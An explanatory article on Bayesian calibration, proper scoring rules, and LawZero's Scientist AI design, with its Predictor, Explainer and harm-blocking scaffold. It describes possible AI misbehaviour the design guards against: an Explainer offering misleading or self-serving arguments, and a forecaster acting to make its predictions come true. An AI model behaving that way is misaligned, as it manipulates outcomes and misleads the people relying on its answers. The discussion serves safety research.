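# Calibrated answers from systems that combine neural prediction with explicit reasoning

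## What a calibrated answer is, and two ways to compute one

Some AI systems answer a question with a probability instead of a yes or no. These answers are calibrated if the probabilities match how often the statements are true. For example, about 70% of the statements that a system gives a probability of 70% should be true. Several research groups also want the probability to follow from the available evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard statistical rule for updating beliefs based on data. To do this, they pair a neural network, which answers immediately, with a slower layer that writes out its assumptions (as sentences, causal diagrams or programs) and computes the answer from them. Scientist AI, proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-workers, is so far a design supported by a formal argument. The other systems are experiments on limited tasks.

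### Bayes' rule with two theories

Suppose there are two theories about an experiment that can succeed or fail. Each trial has a 0.8 chance of success under the optimistic theory and a 0.3 chance under the pessimistic one. Someone with no reason to favour either theory starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. These starting probabilities are called the prior.

Now two trials succeed. Under the optimistic theory that had a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and under the pessimistic theory 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Statisticians call these numbers likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's prior by its likelihood and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

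$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(\text{theory})\,P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory})}{\sum_{\text{all theories}} P(\text{theory})\,P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory})}$$

The products are 0.32 and 0.045, and dividing each by their sum, 0.365, gives new weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. These weights are the posterior. The prediction for the third trial is the average of the two theories' predictions using those weights, 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3, or about 0.74. This average is called the posterior predictive, and it is the probability a Bayesian should give that the next trial will succeed.

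Using only the better theory would give 0.80, which is close to the average in this example, but the difference can be much larger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a worrying case in which two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that some action is harmful. If that explanation puts the chance of harm at 0.9 and the other puts it at zero, the average is 0.45. A system that has settled on the second explanation reports zero. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because a network that assigns all its probability to one good explanation scores as well as one that spreads it over both.

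The 50–50 prior was an assumption. For a general system, Bengio and colleagues want a prior that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. If each extra bit halves the weight, a theory ten bits longer than its competitor starts about a thousand times less probable. The two become equally probable only if the longer theory makes the data about a thousand times more probable than the shorter one does. The number of bits depends on the language in which the theory is written, and Bengio and colleagues leave that choice open.

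### Too many theories, and two ways round that

The sum in Bayes' rule has one term for each theory, so two theories give two terms. The sum can be far longer when the theories are all the causal diagrams over a set of variables, meaning all the ways to draw arrows from causes to effects without a loop. Three variables allow 25 diagrams. Eleven allow about 3.1 × 10²², according to *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (2013). Twenty-one allow roughly 10⁸⁰, which *Efficient Sampling and Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks* (Kuipers, Suter and Moffa, 2018) compares to the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. *Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2024) puts the practical limit for computing the exact posterior at six variables. Theories that people state in ordinary language are even more numerous.

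The difficulty would remain even if we knew the one correct theory. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues uses the example of rain and wet grass. The probability that the grass is wet if it has rained is easy to state. To calculate the probability that it has rained if the grass is wet, we have to consider every other way the grass could have got wet, along with facts not mentioned in the question, such as whether someone turned on a sprinkler. Thirty such yes-or-no facts have about a billion combinations.

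One way around this is to do most of the computation in advance. In amortized inference, researchers draw a theory or a set of parameters from the prior, simulate data from it, and repeat this many times. They then train a network to infer from the simulated data what produced them. A single pass through the trained network gives an approximate posterior for new data. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, compare this to a scientist who spends two decades in school and then answers hard questions in the field quickly, instead of working out each one from nothing. This can save a great deal of computation. *Near-instantaneous Atmospheric Retrievals and Model Comparison with FASTER* (2025) uses the technique to infer the properties of atmospheres from observations. The conventional method takes about ten hours per model, even on fast graphics processors,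 and starts again for each new data set, while the trained network needs almost no computation per question. The technique is now routine enough that *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) offers it as a general software package.

*Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states that the network's approximation is valid only over the range covered by its training simulations. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) adds that a network also learns incidental features of its training set-up, such as the size of the data sets, and generalizes poorly when those change. Outside its range, the network still returns a number, and nothing in that number shows that the network is out of range.

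The other way round the problem is to reason explicitly through a few latent variables, things nobody observed directly that would help to explain what was observed. Suppose the grass is wet and the question is whether it rained. Take "the sprinkler ran last night" as the latent variable, and suppose that, given the wet grass, it has a probability of 0.4. Suppose also that rain has a probability of 0.2 if the sprinkler ran and 0.9 if it did not. Then the probability of rain is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.62. In general, with *x* for the evidence, *y* for the answer and *z* for the latent variable,

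$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

When *z* has too many possible values to list, one can sample some of them and average. This is slower than a single pass, but it lets people dispute individual probabilities. A neighbour who knows that the sprinkler is broken can replace the 0.4 with zero and get 0.9. The answer can still be wrong if the latent variables leave out a relevant cause, as this example leaves out dew, or if the component probabilities are inaccurate. Those probabilities often come from the same kind of network that would have given the quick answer.

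Writers on AI often describe these two methods using terms popularized by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, System 1 for fast, automatic thinking and System 2 for slow, effortful thinking. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a network's immediate estimate "system 1" and an average over proposed latent statements "system 2". This is only an analogy, and they present it as one. Kahneman himself, in a talk published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, called the two systems "fictitious characters" with no distinctive home in the brain. People in AI also disagree about which machines belong under which label. Bengio and Hu report that many researchers liken language models to System 1, but Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write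 their answers out one piece at a time. Plainer terms are "direct answer", for the probability a model gives at once, and "decomposed answer", for the probability computed from the model's probabilities for the latent variables and for the answer given each of them.

### Four things an answer can get right

Accuracy, in the everyday sense, is the share of questions on which the predicted probability falls on the right side of 50%. A spam filter that gives every spam message a 0.51 probability of being spam and every legitimate message 0.49 is perfectly accurate. But its probabilities are badly calibrated, because all the messages at 0.51 are spam rather than about 51% of them.

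*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) traces the calibration condition to the statistician Philip Dawid, who proposed in 1982 that events given probability *p* should occur with frequency *p*, for all values of *p* at once. Even an uninformative forecast can satisfy this condition. Roitman imagines an inbox in which 60% of messages are spam and a filter that assigns 0.6 to every message. The filter is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish an obvious fraud from a friend's letter. It lacks what forecasters call sharpness, the ability to give different cases different probabilities.

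Coherence is agreement among probabilities. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2023) formally states the requirement that a forecaster's probabilities for all future observations together form a single probability measure. Someone who gives 0.7 to rain tomorrow and 0.4 to no rain tomorrow violates it. So does a model whose direct answer to the wet-grass question is 0.8 when its own component probabilities yield 0.62, and we can tell without checking the weather records. Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, as when someone gives 0.9 to heads and 0.1 to tails on a fair coin.

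Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) notes that an easy way to be nearly calibrated about a collection of logical statements is to give each one a probability equal to the fraction that are true. If that fraction is 60%, a statement and its negation each get 0.6 when both are in the collection, although their probabilities should sum to 1. The same paper cites another result of Dawid's from 1982, that a coherent Bayesian must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, whatever events occur. A Bayesian system's confidence in its own calibration is therefore no evidence that it is calibrated.

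Finally, closeness to the Bayesian posterior means how nearly an answer matches the result of a particular calculation. In the opening example, the posterior predictive after two successes was 0.74, so a network that returns 0.80 is off by 0.06, whatever happens on the third trial. Anyone who accepts the prior and the theories can check the calculation on paper.

This last property does not guarantee the others. An exact posterior is coherent by construction, and it is also calibrated if the prior matches the way the world produces its cases. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* reviews simulation studies of evolutionary trees in which, with a matching prior, average posterior probabilities accurately predicted the share of inferences that were correct. With a different prior, the two could differ. For example, suppose a laboratory runs thousands of experiments,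 and the more optimistic of the two theories holds for only one in ten of them. After two successes, someone who starts from 50–50 and calculates correctly gives the third trial a 0.74 probability of success, but among the experiments that began with two successes, the third trial succeeds about 52% of the time.

More trials would shrink that error, because the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. But they generally do not help if the theories themselves are wrong, as Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, and in practice the theories are almost never exactly right. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives a simple example in which the only theories considered are that a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and neither is true. If the coin is fair, each head multiplies the odds for the 0.8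 theory by four, and each tail divides them by four. A run of 55 heads in 100 tosses is unremarkable (a fair coin strays at least that far from 50 in more than a third of such runs), yet it leaves odds of 4¹⁰, about a million to one, in favour of 0.8. The posterior predictive probability of heads on the next toss is then 0.80, but the correct probability is 0.50. With more tosses, the imbalance between heads and tails tends to grow, and so does the misplaced certainty.

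This also happens outside toy examples. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined a well-known comparison of nine macroeconomic models in which one model had received a posterior probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resamples, one model received a probability above 0.99, but which model it was varied among five of the nine.

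Jewson reviews one remedy, raising the likelihood to a power below 1 so that the data count for less. With a power of 0.1, the million-to-one odds on the coin fall to four to one and the prediction falls to 0.68. This is better but still wrong, and somebody has to choose the power.

### Scoring a stated probability

Rewarding good probabilities, whether from a person or a network in training, requires a penalty that depends on the stated probability and the outcome. Two such penalties are standard. Let *q* be the stated probability of an event, and let *y* be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950, is (*q* − *y*)². The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is −log *q* if the event occurs and −log(1 − *q*) if it does not. Lower scores are better for both.

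Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability *p* and considers announcing some other number *q*. With probability *p* the Brier penalty will be (1 − *q*)², and with probability 1 − *p* it will be *q*². The expected penalty is therefore

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give the same two pieces. No choice of *q* affects *p*(1 − *p*), which is the price of the event's being uncertain. The other piece, (*q* − *p*)², is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive everywhere else, so the forecaster does best by announcing exactly *p*. A score for which honesty is the unique best policy in this way is strictly proper, and the log score is strictly proper too. Roitman works out the expected penalties for a belief of 0.7:

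| Announced probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 (overconfident) | 0.250 | 0.764 |
| 0.5 (hedging) | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The derivation shows that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their belief *p* honestly, even if *p* is inaccurate. In training, recorded outcomes take the place of the belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, show that the expected score is then lowest when the stated probabilities match the actual conditional probabilities, which are the frequencies among cases that share the same inputs.

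Counting right and wrong answers gives no such incentive. Roitman says that accuracy is not a proper score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) more precisely calls accuracy proper but not strictly proper, because no alternative does better than honesty but many do equally well. If a system's belief is 0.7, its expected accuracy is the same whether it announces 0.7, 0.51 or 0.99.

The Brier and log scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.99 to something that turns out false, the Brier penalty is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The log penalty is 4.6 and has no maximum; at a stated probability of 100%, it is infinite. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) treats this unbounded penalty as a drawback when the aim is to train human forecasters. Roitman prefers the log score because of it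 where false confidence would be catastrophic. The choice of score matters because two strictly proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that even unlimited data will not resolve the difference.

A strictly proper score penalizes both miscalibration and lack of sharpness in one number, so a filter that classifies more messages correctly can still get a worse score. In the earlier inbox with 60% spam, the filter that always states 0.6 has a Brier score of 0.24. Roitman compares it with a filter that gives 0.95 to 500 messages, of which 400 are spam, and 0.05 to another 500, of which 200 are spam. The second filter classifies 70% of the messages correctly, against 60% for the first, but its Brier score is worse, at about 0.27. Replacing its two probabilities with the true spam frequencies, 0.8 and 0.4, would lower the score to 0.20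 without changing how it classifies any message.

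## The Scientist AI proposal: a fast predictor and a generator of explanations

Scientist AI is a design for a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its developers want it to approximate the Bayesian posterior, given a fixed dataset, for any statement people can express in words, mathematics or code. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, does most of the work. Bengio founded it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

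### From an idealized scientist to a Predictor

The idea dates from 2023, when Bengio and Hu proposed keeping a compact model of the world separate from the large network that uses it to answer questions. In a May 2023 essay, *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?*, Bengio argued for systems based on an idealized scientist, who forms theories and answers questions but does not act on the world. In a February 2024 essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he added the specific task of estimating an upper limit on the probability that a proposed action would do serious harm. He expected the limit to become more accurate with more computing power.

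The February 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues turned these essays into a research plan, still without equations. The plan combines a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference machine that answers questions. Both represent uncertainty explicitly. The training objective would have a single best solution, so more computing power would bring the system closer to it. The system would help scientists, support research on more capable AI, and check actions that other AI systems propose.

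In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he spent about eight months turning intuitions of this kind into precise mathematical conditions. He and his colleagues set out the result in their July 2026 paper. The central component of their proposal is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. A second component, the Explainer, is a trained generator that proposes other statements worth considering. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues call the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator.

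The 2026 system has no exact counterpart to the 2025 world model. The Explainer now proposes explanations, one question at a time. Complete theories of the world now appear in the mathematical definition of the right answer, and no part of the system has to generate one.

### Sentences as true-or-false variables

Scientist AI defines each variable by a sentence, whereas a conventional statistical model defines a variable such as rainfall by a column of measurements. Every valid statement has its own variable, which equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid because it describes a definite property of the world, even though nobody yet knows whether it is true. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not valid, but they become valid when reworded to describe a person, as in "Yoshua said hello" and "Yoshua prefers red to other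 colors".

The Predictor takes a context *x* and a statement *y*, either of which can combine several statements using "and" and "not". It returns a single probability, written *Q*(*y* | *x*). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which the input is the Montreal sentence and the output is 0.05. An ordinary language model also computes probabilities, but for the words that might come next. A sentence can be a very likely continuation of a text and still be false, as in a novel.

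A data set can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sentences. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Bengio (2025) relies on language to handle the rest. A network that has learned from other sentences what "rain", "Montreal" and dates refer to can respond to a new combination of them, much as language models do now. When a listener asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio named this one. The network's interpretation of a sentence could drift from what the words say, and he had arguments against that but could not rule it out.

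The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it can use only what is in the context or what it learned during training.

### Marking who said what

Internet text mixes measurements with jokes, sales talk and lies, usually without labels to tell them apart. A step called contextualization rewrites this text into a new data set with two kinds of records. A factual observation states a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven result. A communication act states that a named source said something at a given place and time. Bengio used to call this step the "truthification pipeline" because every record it produces is supposed to be true.

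The 2026 paper takes an example from the Flat Earth Society, which claims in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The contextualized record states only that the society's page made this claim in 2025, which is true whether or not the Earth accelerates upward. The claim itself becomes a separate statement, and the Predictor has to give it a probability. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with pages that say the Earth is flat. A language model trained on those pages would learn to repeat the claim, and each further page would make the problem harder to fix. A network trained on contextualized records would instead learn more about the people who post such pages.

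The two kinds of record also let users ask two kinds of question. A user can ask about the Earth itself by entering "The Earth is flat", which should get a probability near 0, or about what people say by entering "The Flat Earth Society says that the Earth is flat", which should get a probability near 1. Bengio explained in the talk that the second kind of question yields roughly what a language model already provides, a forecast of what people would write. The reason for building the system is to answer the first kind.

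The line between factual records and communication acts is less clear than the definition suggests. The 2026 paper's example of a factual record is "The Earth orbits the Sun", and LawZero's account adds "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Neither is a direct measurement, a program's output or a theorem, and the paper elsewhere treats scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. The posterior takes every factual record as certain, so contrary evidence cannot lower the probability of a false statement entered as a fact, though it could if the statement were entered as somebody's claim. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors of this kind and recommend checks on data quality.

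### The truth of a reported claim

Verified facts will be scarce outside mathematics and the sciences that rely on measurement. For questions about history, psychology or what people want, nearly all the records will show only that somebody claimed something. A network trained to predict those records could do well by learning who says what. The probabilities it gave to plain factual statements would then hardly affect its score, so training would do little to make them accurate.

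The design closes this gap by requiring the Explainer to include "*X* is true" among the latent variables that might explain any record of someone claiming *X*. The Predictor must then assign a probability to *X* itself, and that probability affects how well it predicts the claim. The Explainer may add other latents, such as the claimant's motives or the habits of the claimant's group.

How much a statement should change a probability depends on its source. Suppose the claim that a compound lowers blood pressure has a prior probability of 0.5. A careful laboratory has a 0.8 probability of reporting that the compound works if the claim is true, and a 0.1 probability if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the laboratory's report raises the claim's probability to 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. A company that sells the compound has a 0.95 probability of saying that it works if the claim is true, and a 0.90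 probability if it is false, so its announcement raises the claim's probability only to about 0.51.

The other latents also matter. Suppose 100 accounts post the company's message. If a model treats the posts as independent, each one multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, and together they bring the odds to about 220 to 1 in favour of the compound. A latent statement such as "these accounts all copy one press release" removes this effect, because the 100 posts are then evidence of only one decision to publish. So labelling the posts as claims is not enough to protect the Predictor from repetition, and it also has to find the explanation that they have a common origin. Bengio made a similar point to 80,000 Hours when he said that if many people say the Earth is flat, a good explanation would be that they form a group with a shared false belief.

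### A direct answer of 0.55 and a decomposed answer of 0.41

Once trained, the Predictor can answer a question in two ways. Suppose someone asks whether the 8:15 train will be cancelled tomorrow. The network can give a direct answer, a probability of 0.55, in a single pass.

For the decomposed answer, the Explainer first proposes something that would bear on the matter, such as "the drivers are on strike tomorrow". It supplies only the sentence. The Predictor gives the sentence a probability, say 0.3. It then estimates how likely a cancellation is if there is a strike, 0.9, and if there is none, 0.2. The result is

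$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41$$

All the numbers come from one network, and they are inconsistent. If the conditional estimates of 0.9 and 0.2 are right, a direct answer of 0.55 requires the probability of a strike to be 0.5, but the network's estimate is 0.3. At least one of these four numbers must be wrong, and the arithmetic doesn't show which.

Real questions need more than one latent. The Explainer can propose a small set of statements together with an order in which to evaluate them, for example a storm overnight, then fallen trees on the line, then the cancellation. The Predictor draws a value of true or false for the storm according to the probability it gives it. It does the same for the trees, given the value drawn for the storm, and then states the probability of a cancellation given both. The system repeats this with other draws and other proposed sets,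 and averages the results. With *K* repetitions, where *z*⁽ᵏ⁾ stands for the statements proposed in repetition *k* and the truth values drawn for them, the answer is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(y \mid x, z^{(k)}\big)$$

Sampling adds noise. In the strike example, each draw yields either 0.9 or 0.2, and the average of ten draws typically misses 0.41 by about 0.10. This error is too large to reliably distinguish the average from the direct answer of 0.55. With 100 draws, the typical error falls to about 0.03. More draws don't correct errors in the probabilities 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2 themselves.

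If the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, the Explainer would be unnecessary, because averaging over a strike, a storm or any other latent variable would give the same probability as answering directly. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent authority on what is true. It is useful when the network is imperfect and some questions are easier for it than others. For example, the network may be unable to tell directly whether a mathematical conjecture follows from the axioms, but it may be able to judge each step of a proposed proof sketch and become much more confident as a result.

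Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that the Explainer need not be neutral. It may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally, just as a mathematician can check a proof from an untrustworthy source. The comparison holds fully only if the Predictor is coherent. Suppose that, for the same train, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.1 to the latent "the line is flooded", and puts the probability of a cancellation at 0.95 if the line is flooded and 0.40 if it is not. The decomposed answer is then about 0.46 instead of 0.41. An Explainer could therefore shift the result by choosing between strikes and floods, without stating anything false. Training is supposed to shrink such gaps, and the system can return the proposed statements with its answer so that people can inspect them. Bengio and colleagues give no rule for choosing between a direct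 and a decomposed answer when the two disagree.

### Causal models as programs

The posterior needs a set of theories to average over, and in the 2026 paper these theories are causal models. A causal model says, for every variable, which other variables are its direct causes and what rule fixes its value from theirs and some randomness. That rule is the causal mechanism. With one variable for every possible sentence, nobody could write the rules out as a list. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat a causal model as a computer program that takes the name of any variable and returns its rule. A toy program might contain this entry:

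```
variable:  "the grass at place P is wet on day D"
causes:    "it rained at P on day D"
           "the sprinkler at P ran on day D"
chance:    three fair coin flips
rule:      true if it rained,
           or if the sprinkler ran and the coins were not all heads
```

The coin flips make the sprinkler fail to wet the grass one time in eight. One entry covers every lawn and every day, so a short program can apply to an unlimited number of sentences. It also lets past observations inform forecasts, because the paper requires each future variable to share its mechanism with some past variable. Anything learned from data about wet lawns last year therefore applies to lawns next year.

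Each program is also a statement that all its rules hold, so it can have a probability like any other statement. Bengio and colleagues require every causal model to start with a prior probability above zero. They again suggest a prior that falls exponentially with the length of the description, so a program that makes a special exception for one garden starts out less probable than the same program without it. They also assume that at least one program describes the world correctly, on the grounds that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. This is a strong assumption, and Bayesian answers can go badly wrong when all the theories under consideration are false, as with the fair coin in the previous section.

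Several programs can describe the same world. One might make an object's mass in kilograms the cause of its mass in pounds, and another might do the reverse. The framework cannot distinguish them, and the paper leaves a better treatment of such logical constraints to later work.

Causal models can answer some questions that correlations alone cannot. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and the sprinkler runs on 20%, independently of the rain. Under the rule above, the grass is wet on about 42% of days, and someone who finds it wet should raise the probability of rain from 0.30 to about 0.71. Suppose instead that a gardener soaks the lawn with a hose whatever the weather. The wet grass is then not evidence of rain, so the probability stays at 0.30. In the model, the gardener's action replaces the rule for wet grass with the constant "true" and leaves every other rule unchanged. Causality researchers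 call this an intervention and write it do(wet).

The formal requirement on the Predictor covers one kind of intervention, releasing a particular answer from the system. Releasing a forecast can change what happens next but cannot change the past. The paper suggests teaching the Predictor this by training it on examples from small causal diagrams and on toy situations in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. The 2026 paper sketches how to add statements about interventions to its formal language, which does not yet include them.

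The programs define the Predictor's target, which is the number a perfect Bayesian would give, even though nobody could calculate it exactly. The Predictor need not run them. It is a function from a pair of sentences to a number, and it would satisfy the paper's requirements if that number were close to the posterior, whether or not the network contained anything resembling a causal program.

Earlier, less formal accounts suggest a more ambitious design. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025), a set of slides from October 2025, describes latent variables "named in natural language statements, causal mechanisms as code, generated by a neural network". In that design, a network would write the mechanisms as code that people could read and perhaps run. The slide does not explain how the code would be used to produce an answer. In the 2026 paper, the Explainer may arrange its statements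 in a chain or a diagram, but it does not have to write code. Fornasiere and colleagues fall somewhere in between. They expect the generator to propose causal mechanisms in a form that people can inspect, and they ultimately aim for a full causal world model. Other research groups have built systems that write and run such programs, but on much narrower problems.

### What training may and may not reward

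The 2026 paper states what the training objective has to achieve and leaves its form open. Write *J*(*Q*) for the penalty that training gives to a Predictor *Q*, and *P*ₙ for the posterior after *n* records. The requirement is

$$J(P_n) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(Q) > 0 \ \text{for every other } Q$$

A Predictor therefore incurs some penalty for an error on any question the objective covers, even one that no record settles. A strictly proper score such as the log score achieves part of this, but it requires a recorded outcome, and most latent statements will never have one. For those statements, Bengio and colleagues want training to remove inconsistencies like the one between 0.55 and 0.41 above. Since coherent answers can still be wrong, the objective also has to tie them to the prior and the data. As an early implementation, the paper cites a 2022 method by Tristan Deleu and co-workers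 that learns to sample causal diagrams.

A second requirement is that the training objective, the procedure that updates the network, and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on the effects of releasing the network's answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who must also predict the result. The player can guarantee an accurate prediction by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose. A forecasting system rewarded for accuracy after its forecasts had influenced events would have a similar incentive to make its forecasts come true.

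The rule forbids some things that engineers would normally consider good practice. Suppose two versions of a flood forecaster fit the historical data equally well, and the developers try each in a different city for a month. They must not keep the version whose forecasts proved more accurate in use, because it might have become more accurate by affecting how people behaved. They can, however, add what happened to the data set as ordinary records and start a new training run. The Predictor can also learn to estimate what would happen if it released a certain forecast, as long as training scores that estimate against the posterior and not by whether the result was welcome.

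Because forecasts can change what they describe, a separate layer of conventional code, the scaffold, decides what to release. Suppose that drivers avoid a road when they hear that it will be congested, so that after an announcement of *q* the true probability of congestion is 0.8 − 0.6*q*. Announcing 0.8 would lower the probability to 0.32, making the forecast badly wrong. Only an announcement of 0.5 remains correct after drivers react. Some situations have several such self-consistent values. For example, a rumoured shortage may happen only if people expect it. Other situations have none. The scaffold must then choose by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the value with the lower predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering these "what if you said *q*" questions accurately remains an open problem.

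The scaffold can also withhold an answer. The developers specify an outcome they regard as harmful. Before an answer is released, the Predictor estimates the probability of that outcome with and without the release, and the scaffold blocks the answer if the increase is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction". The same test could screen the actions of other AI systems, which is LawZero's first planned application. The 2026 paper adds a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that would defeat the test, and a separate argument about when to trust the Predictor's confident answers.

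### What the design leaves open

Contextualization is the largest gap. The paper specifies what the contextualized data must look like but says it provides no completed algorithm for producing them. Somebody would have to decide, for trillions of words, what counts as a claim, who made it, and whether it meets the standard for a fact. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin suggested having existing language models label the sources and draw up a starting list of facts that 99.9% of people would accept, with some human oversight. Bengio replied that an early system of this kind was "exactly the plan". This would be a practical start, but near-universal agreement is a different standard from measurement or proof. The list would contain the errors that nearly everybody shares, and the Predictor would treat them as certain.

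The paper does not give a formula for the objective *J*, a procedure for training the Explainer, or the number of sets of latents to sample. Like the 2025 paper, it does not specify the language in which to measure a theory's length. It also leaves measuring how far a Predictor with limited computing power is from the posterior to future work. This last omission is awkward for users because the safety margins the paper recommends depend on the size of that error.

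The full design and the likely first experiments have different starting points. The paper says that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model. Fornasiere and colleagues prefer a network with random initial settings because it has no goals to begin with. But the paper also suggests adapting an existing language model with contextualized data and the new objective, as a cheaper test of whether the approach improves safety and reasoning. Bengio acknowledged in the interview that the mathematics would probably not apply to the first rough versions because they would not meet all of its conditions.

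### What existed by December 2026

The July 2026 paper reports no experiments and lists the empirical validation of contextualization among the tasks ahead. It proposes some tests for a future Predictor, such as checking whether its answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question, and comparing its answers to "*X* is true" and "someone said *X*". Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as "currently underway" and plan to evaluate each component at increasing scales.

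On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which it called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that training a Scientist AI should cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size, since only the data processing and the objective differ. Nobody has tested that estimate at scale, and it depends on a contextualization process that is not yet finished. He also said that a version that could act as a full agent would probably need as much computing power as the most advanced current models, which LawZero could not afford on its own.

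In late 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed no results from a trained Predictor either. It listed the February 2025 paper, the non-technical overview and one experimental study, which found that existing language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. The page omitted the July paper, so it may be missing other work too. In November, Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. So far as the published record shows, nobody had yet measured how well a Scientist AI Predictor is calibrated, or whether an Explainer improves its answers.

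## Scientist AI's argument that its confident answers can be trusted

There is no trained Predictor to test, so the case for trusting its confident answers rests on an argument. In his October 2025 slides, Bengio claimed that a sufficiently capable Scientist AI, trained and calibrated as planned, would be "epistemically correct", meaning that "when it issues a high-confidence claim, it is trustworthy." The July 2026 paper makes a more precise and more modest version of this claim, called epistemic caution. It also gives a proof, but the proof assumes most of the conclusion.

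### A classifier that can answer "unknown"

The 2025 argument treats the system as a classifier that outputs "true" if a statement's probability is close enough to 1, "false" if it is close enough to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. The training examples are statements whose truth has been established, such as proven theorems.

According to *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), the statements that are certainly true or false are mostly those that follow by deduction from what is already known. People can carry out only some of these deductions because their computing power is limited. As its data and computing power grow, a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown" might learn to recognize only the conclusions people can reach, or it might find better methods and recognize more. In Bengio's view, the worst it can do is return "unknown" for something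 it could have settled. A user can therefore rely on "true" and "false" but learns nothing from "unknown".

The slides express the same idea with sets. The facts of human science lie inside the larger set of all true facts, and the classifier should generalize to the smaller set or to something between the two. But the training examples alone do not keep it inside the larger set, because the slides describe a classifier trained only on positive examples, and a rule that is too broad fits those perfectly. For example, the formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39. A classifier trained on those forty facts could learn that the formula always gives a prime. At *n* = 40 the value is 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the classifier would confidently give a false answer.

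A Bayesian could avoid this mistake by keeping some probability on rules under which the pattern eventually breaks, and how much depends on the prior. The 2026 paper therefore compares confident answers with the posterior instead of with the truth, which was the standard in the 2025 argument.

### What epistemic caution requires

The definition uses a level ρ (the Greek letter rho) between 0 and 1. The Predictor fails on a question if its answer is within ρ/2 of certainty while the posterior is more than ρ away from the same certainty. With *Q* for the Predictor's answer and *P*ₙ for the posterior probability, a failure means

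$$Q > 1-\tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_n < 1-\rho, \qquad \text{or} \qquad Q < \tfrac{\rho}{2} \ \text{ and } \ P_n > \rho$$

At a level of 0.1, an answer counts as confident if it is above 0.95 or below 0.05. If it is above 0.95, the posterior has to be at least 0.90, and if it is below 0.05, the posterior has to be at most 0.10.

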